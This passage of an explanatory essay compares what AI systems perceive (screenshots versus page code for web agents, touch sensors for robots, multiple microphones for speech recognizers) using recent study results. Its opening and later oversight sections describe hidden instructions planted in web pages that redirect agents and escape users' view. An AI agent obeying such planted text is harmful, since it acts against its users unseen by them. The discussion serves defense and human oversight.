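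An agent that sees only screenshots never receives most of this hidden text. An agent given both screenshots and the tree isn't protected in the same way, because the tree still contains the text. In a small test in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), planted instructions redirected the agent in 8.7% of runs with the tree alone and 10.5% with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using only screenshots isn't a complete defense, because models can read text too faint for people to notice, according to *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026).

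An agent that receives both the code and the screen as inputs could treat an instruction that appears only in the code as suspicious, much as a car could slow down when its lidar and camera readings conflict. The agent would need to allow for legitimate hidden text, such as image descriptions for blind users.

### Robots with and without touch

People handle objects by touch as well as sight, so a robot hand guided only by cameras lacks a sense that people use. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, measured how much this matters in 1,000 trials with a robot arm. All versions of the robot learned from the same demonstrations and had two cameras, one showing the scene and the other the robot's own view. Some also had a camera on the wrist, pressure-sensing pads on the fingers, or both.

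| Task (60 trials per version) | Two cameras | With wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Plug into a socket | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch helped most where the cameras couldn't see the contact between the fingers and the object. When the robot placed a rigid block in plain view, it succeeded 60% of the time with or without touch. The wrist camera seems to have made the touch-equipped robot do worse in two tasks, but those differences could be chance. The experiment used one robot, one kind of touch sensor and one training run per version, so the exact gains may not carry over to other robots.

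Touch sensors did not help some other robots. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two camera-only systems with versions that had touch sensors. The better camera-only system tightened a screw with an Allen key in 17 of 30 trials, while its touch version succeeded in 3. The touch version did about the same or slightly worse at threading a nut, plugging in a charger and opening a door.

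The sensors were part of the problem because they covered only the inner fingertips and couldn't register a collision with the back of a finger. The networks also failed to use what the sensors did record. The people who demonstrated the charger task felt around for the holes in the socket. The networks received the touch readings from those demonstrations but didn't learn to search the same way.

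General models can make some use of touch without special training. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used simulated touch sensors that produce pictures of a soft pad as it deforms. GPT-6 Astra can read these like any other image. When the model was given a few demonstrations, adding the pictures raised its average success rate from 76.3% to 93.8% on one benchmark, but only from 80.6% to 81.8% on another.

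Cameras may explain the difference. Most tasks on the first benchmark provided a single fixed view, while the second always included a wrist camera as well. With vision alone, the model could often tell a rough object from a smooth one by its ridges. Touch also increased the cost by 42%. Performance fell on four of the 19 tasks, by only one or two trials each.

Training with touch sensors can help a robot even after it loses them. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that uses touch data during training and only cameras afterward. A robot trained this way succeeded in 72.5% of physical trials, compared with 50% for a robot trained without touch. The best achievable error was the same for both, so the improvement came from training experience. With the camera images at half brightness, the success rates were 66% and 39%, while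 a robot that still had its touch sensors succeeded 74% of the time. The difference between 66% and 74% is only six trials out of 80, so most of the measurable benefit of touch here came through training.

### Speech in noise

Speech recognizers outperform people in at least some noisy conditions. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), OpenAI's Whisper and Nvidia's Parakeet transcribed noisy speech more accurately than human annotators in every setting tested. Using software to remove noise from the recordings made both the people and the recognizers less accurate.

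Cleaning a recording, like turning a camera's raw readings into a picture for people, can make the input easier to process but may also remove details a good recognizer would have used. One of the cleaning methods got the highest scores for sound quality despite poor recognition.

A second microphone, by contrast, adds information. Suppose software lines up the recordings from $M$ microphones so that the speaker's voice coincides in all of them, then adds them together. The voice has amplitude $a$ in each recording, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent between microphones. The ratio of signal power to noise power becomes

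$$\frac{(Ma)^2}{M\sigma^2} = M\,\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Averaging the signals from six microphones would improve the signal-to-noise ratio sixfold if the noise at each microphone were independent. Nearby microphones pick up correlated background noise, but software can use small differences in arrival time to favor sound from the speaker's direction. People do something similar with two ears, but they can't when both ears hear the same single-microphone recording.

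The CHiME-4 competition of 2016 tested speech recognizers on people reading sentences into a tablet on buses, in cafés and beside roads. The winning system got 9.2% of words wrong with one microphone, 3.9% with two and 2.2% with six. Recognizers have improved a lot since then, so extra microphones would probably prevent fewer errors today.

Some speech recognizers lose information before it reaches the model. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that dictation systems got 0.8% to 2.5% of words wrong in normal speech, but four of them left out 26% to 32% of whispered words. In one version of Whisper, a filter meant to detect speech discarded so much of the whispering that the error rate rose from 1.0% to 42.9%. Several other systems transcribed whispers with few errors, so the sound contained enough information.

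Recognizers can also score about as well as people while using different cues. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) studied phrases where context didn't help identify a word. Second-language listeners used vowel length, which helps distinguish words such as "sheep" and "ship." Whisper didn't use vowel length in the same way, but its accuracy on those words was only slightly higher than theirs.

### Copying how people judge similarity

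The evidence on representations comes mainly from vision. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, consider a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog or a chair?" The learner's idea of similarity differs from the teacher's on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these questions. Each answer then gives the learner

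$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, that is 0.53 bits, so the learner needs about two answers for each useful bit. At 0.4 it needs about 34, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. At 0.9 they become as useful as at 0.1, because a learner who knows that it nearly always disagrees can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which models with a middling similarity to people learn worst from a few examples.

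They tested this with 491 image models and more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, and found the U shape. They also compared the five models most aligned with people, the five closest to average and the five least aligned on difficult images:

| Images | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that models often misread | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
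| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but each figure is an average of only five models. Across all 491 models, after adjusting for accuracy on ordinary photographs, a model's distance from average alignment explains only about 3% to 6% of the variation on these tests. Models of one design, BEiT, all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the high scores among the least aligned models may come more from that design than from being unlike people.

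Changing a model's alignment is a better test of cause and effect. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), using people's choices of the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted one large model to predict those choices, had it judge many new sets of three, and trained other models to reproduce its judgments. One of those models had originally grouped lizards with plants and fruit of similar color or texture, but after the training it grouped them with other animals.

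When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained models 66% to 69%. Guessing would score 33%. The retrained models also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from a single example. Every model improved on the often-misread photographs, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These gains are good evidence that human judgments can make image models more robust to unfamiliar pictures, although a model's general similarity to people poorly predicts its resistance to deliberate attacks. In driving, human groupings are likely to help with cases such as a pedestrian in an animal costume. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that these groupings may not help with problems such as protein folding, where people have no useful intuitions to copy.

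### Reasons to copy human channels

People design roads, signs and screens for their own senses, which is a reason to give AI systems similar ones. This argument is strongest for computer use. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, uses screenshots in its main tests because every platform has them, while accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also recommends visual input for agents that have to work across many programs.

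Developers quickly notice when a button doesn't appear on the screen, but they may never notice that it lacks a label for screen readers. In the newer of its datasets, *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that 43% of the interface elements it counted as needing a description had none. For input controls, the figure was 73%. Some of the unlabeled elements may be decorations that don't need a description.

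The same argument supports giving robots a sense of touch, because people design plugs, lids and handles for hands that can feel. It also supports giving speech systems microphones that record what ears can hear, but it doesn't limit the number of microphones.

Human channels also have far more training data. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings, about as much sound as a person hears in 124 years of waking life. No comparable collection of touch data exists, which may be one reason the robots in ContactBench used touch so poorly. Presenting touch as pictures lets a model apply some of what it learned from ordinary images. Computer use is an exception, because the web also supplies enormous quantities of page code. A shortage of data for a new sensor may also be temporary, because a company can collect more once the sensor is in use.

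A third advantage is that a supervisor can check what the system received. A user who looks at an agent's screenshot will usually see whatever misled it. An agent that reads the page's code can also be misled by hidden instructions, which a user looking at the page won't see. Anyone can replay a voice recording, but a robot's touch readings are harder to check, because few people can tell from a pressure map whether a plug is straight. For robots and speech systems, this is a reason to record at least one input that people can interpret, but not a reason to leave out other sensors. For computer use, it also counts against letting the agent read the code.

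### Reasons to add other channels

A system that uses only human channels inherits their limits. Training can't let a camera see inside an opaque bag, just as it can't let a pilot see the information from another aircraft's transponder. Screenshots have subtler limits. *Tactile* (2026), which proposes combining screenshots with accessibility data, points out that an agent can't necessarily tell from the word "Send" on the screen whether it belongs to a working button. The agent could click to find out, but it can't always undo the result. Human performance doesn't always mark the limit of a channel, however, since speech recognizers can do better than people with the same recording.

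Designers who limit a system to human senses may also discard measurements that are easy or inexpensive to obtain. A browser downloads a page's HTML before it draws anything, so using the HTML requires no extra collection. It does require more processing, because the HTML in Enomoto and colleagues' test was about eight times as long as the tree. The touch pads in Yang, Tangri and colleagues' experiment were inexpensive, and many phones already have several microphones. Such measurements are worth using only if the software can benefit from them. HTML raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 17.5 percentage points but lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 18.8.

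The remaining objection matters most when a person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, because the two may fail together if they depend on the same channel. In *Too Good to Be True*, people's accuracy on individual utterances correlated with that of various versions of Whisper at 0.82 to 0.87. Someone checking a transcript against a noisy recording will therefore tend to struggle with the same sentences as the recognizer. A remote operator watching a robot's camera feed can't see into the bag either, and a convincing fake button can fool both an agent and its user.

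But people and AI systems that receive the same input don't always make the same mistakes. A person could easily catch the whispered words that some dictation systems dropped, because the recording was clear and the software was at fault. A human supervisor is most useful for catching this kind of error. When the recording or image lacks the necessary information, another microphone or a touch sensor is likely to help more than having a person review the same data.
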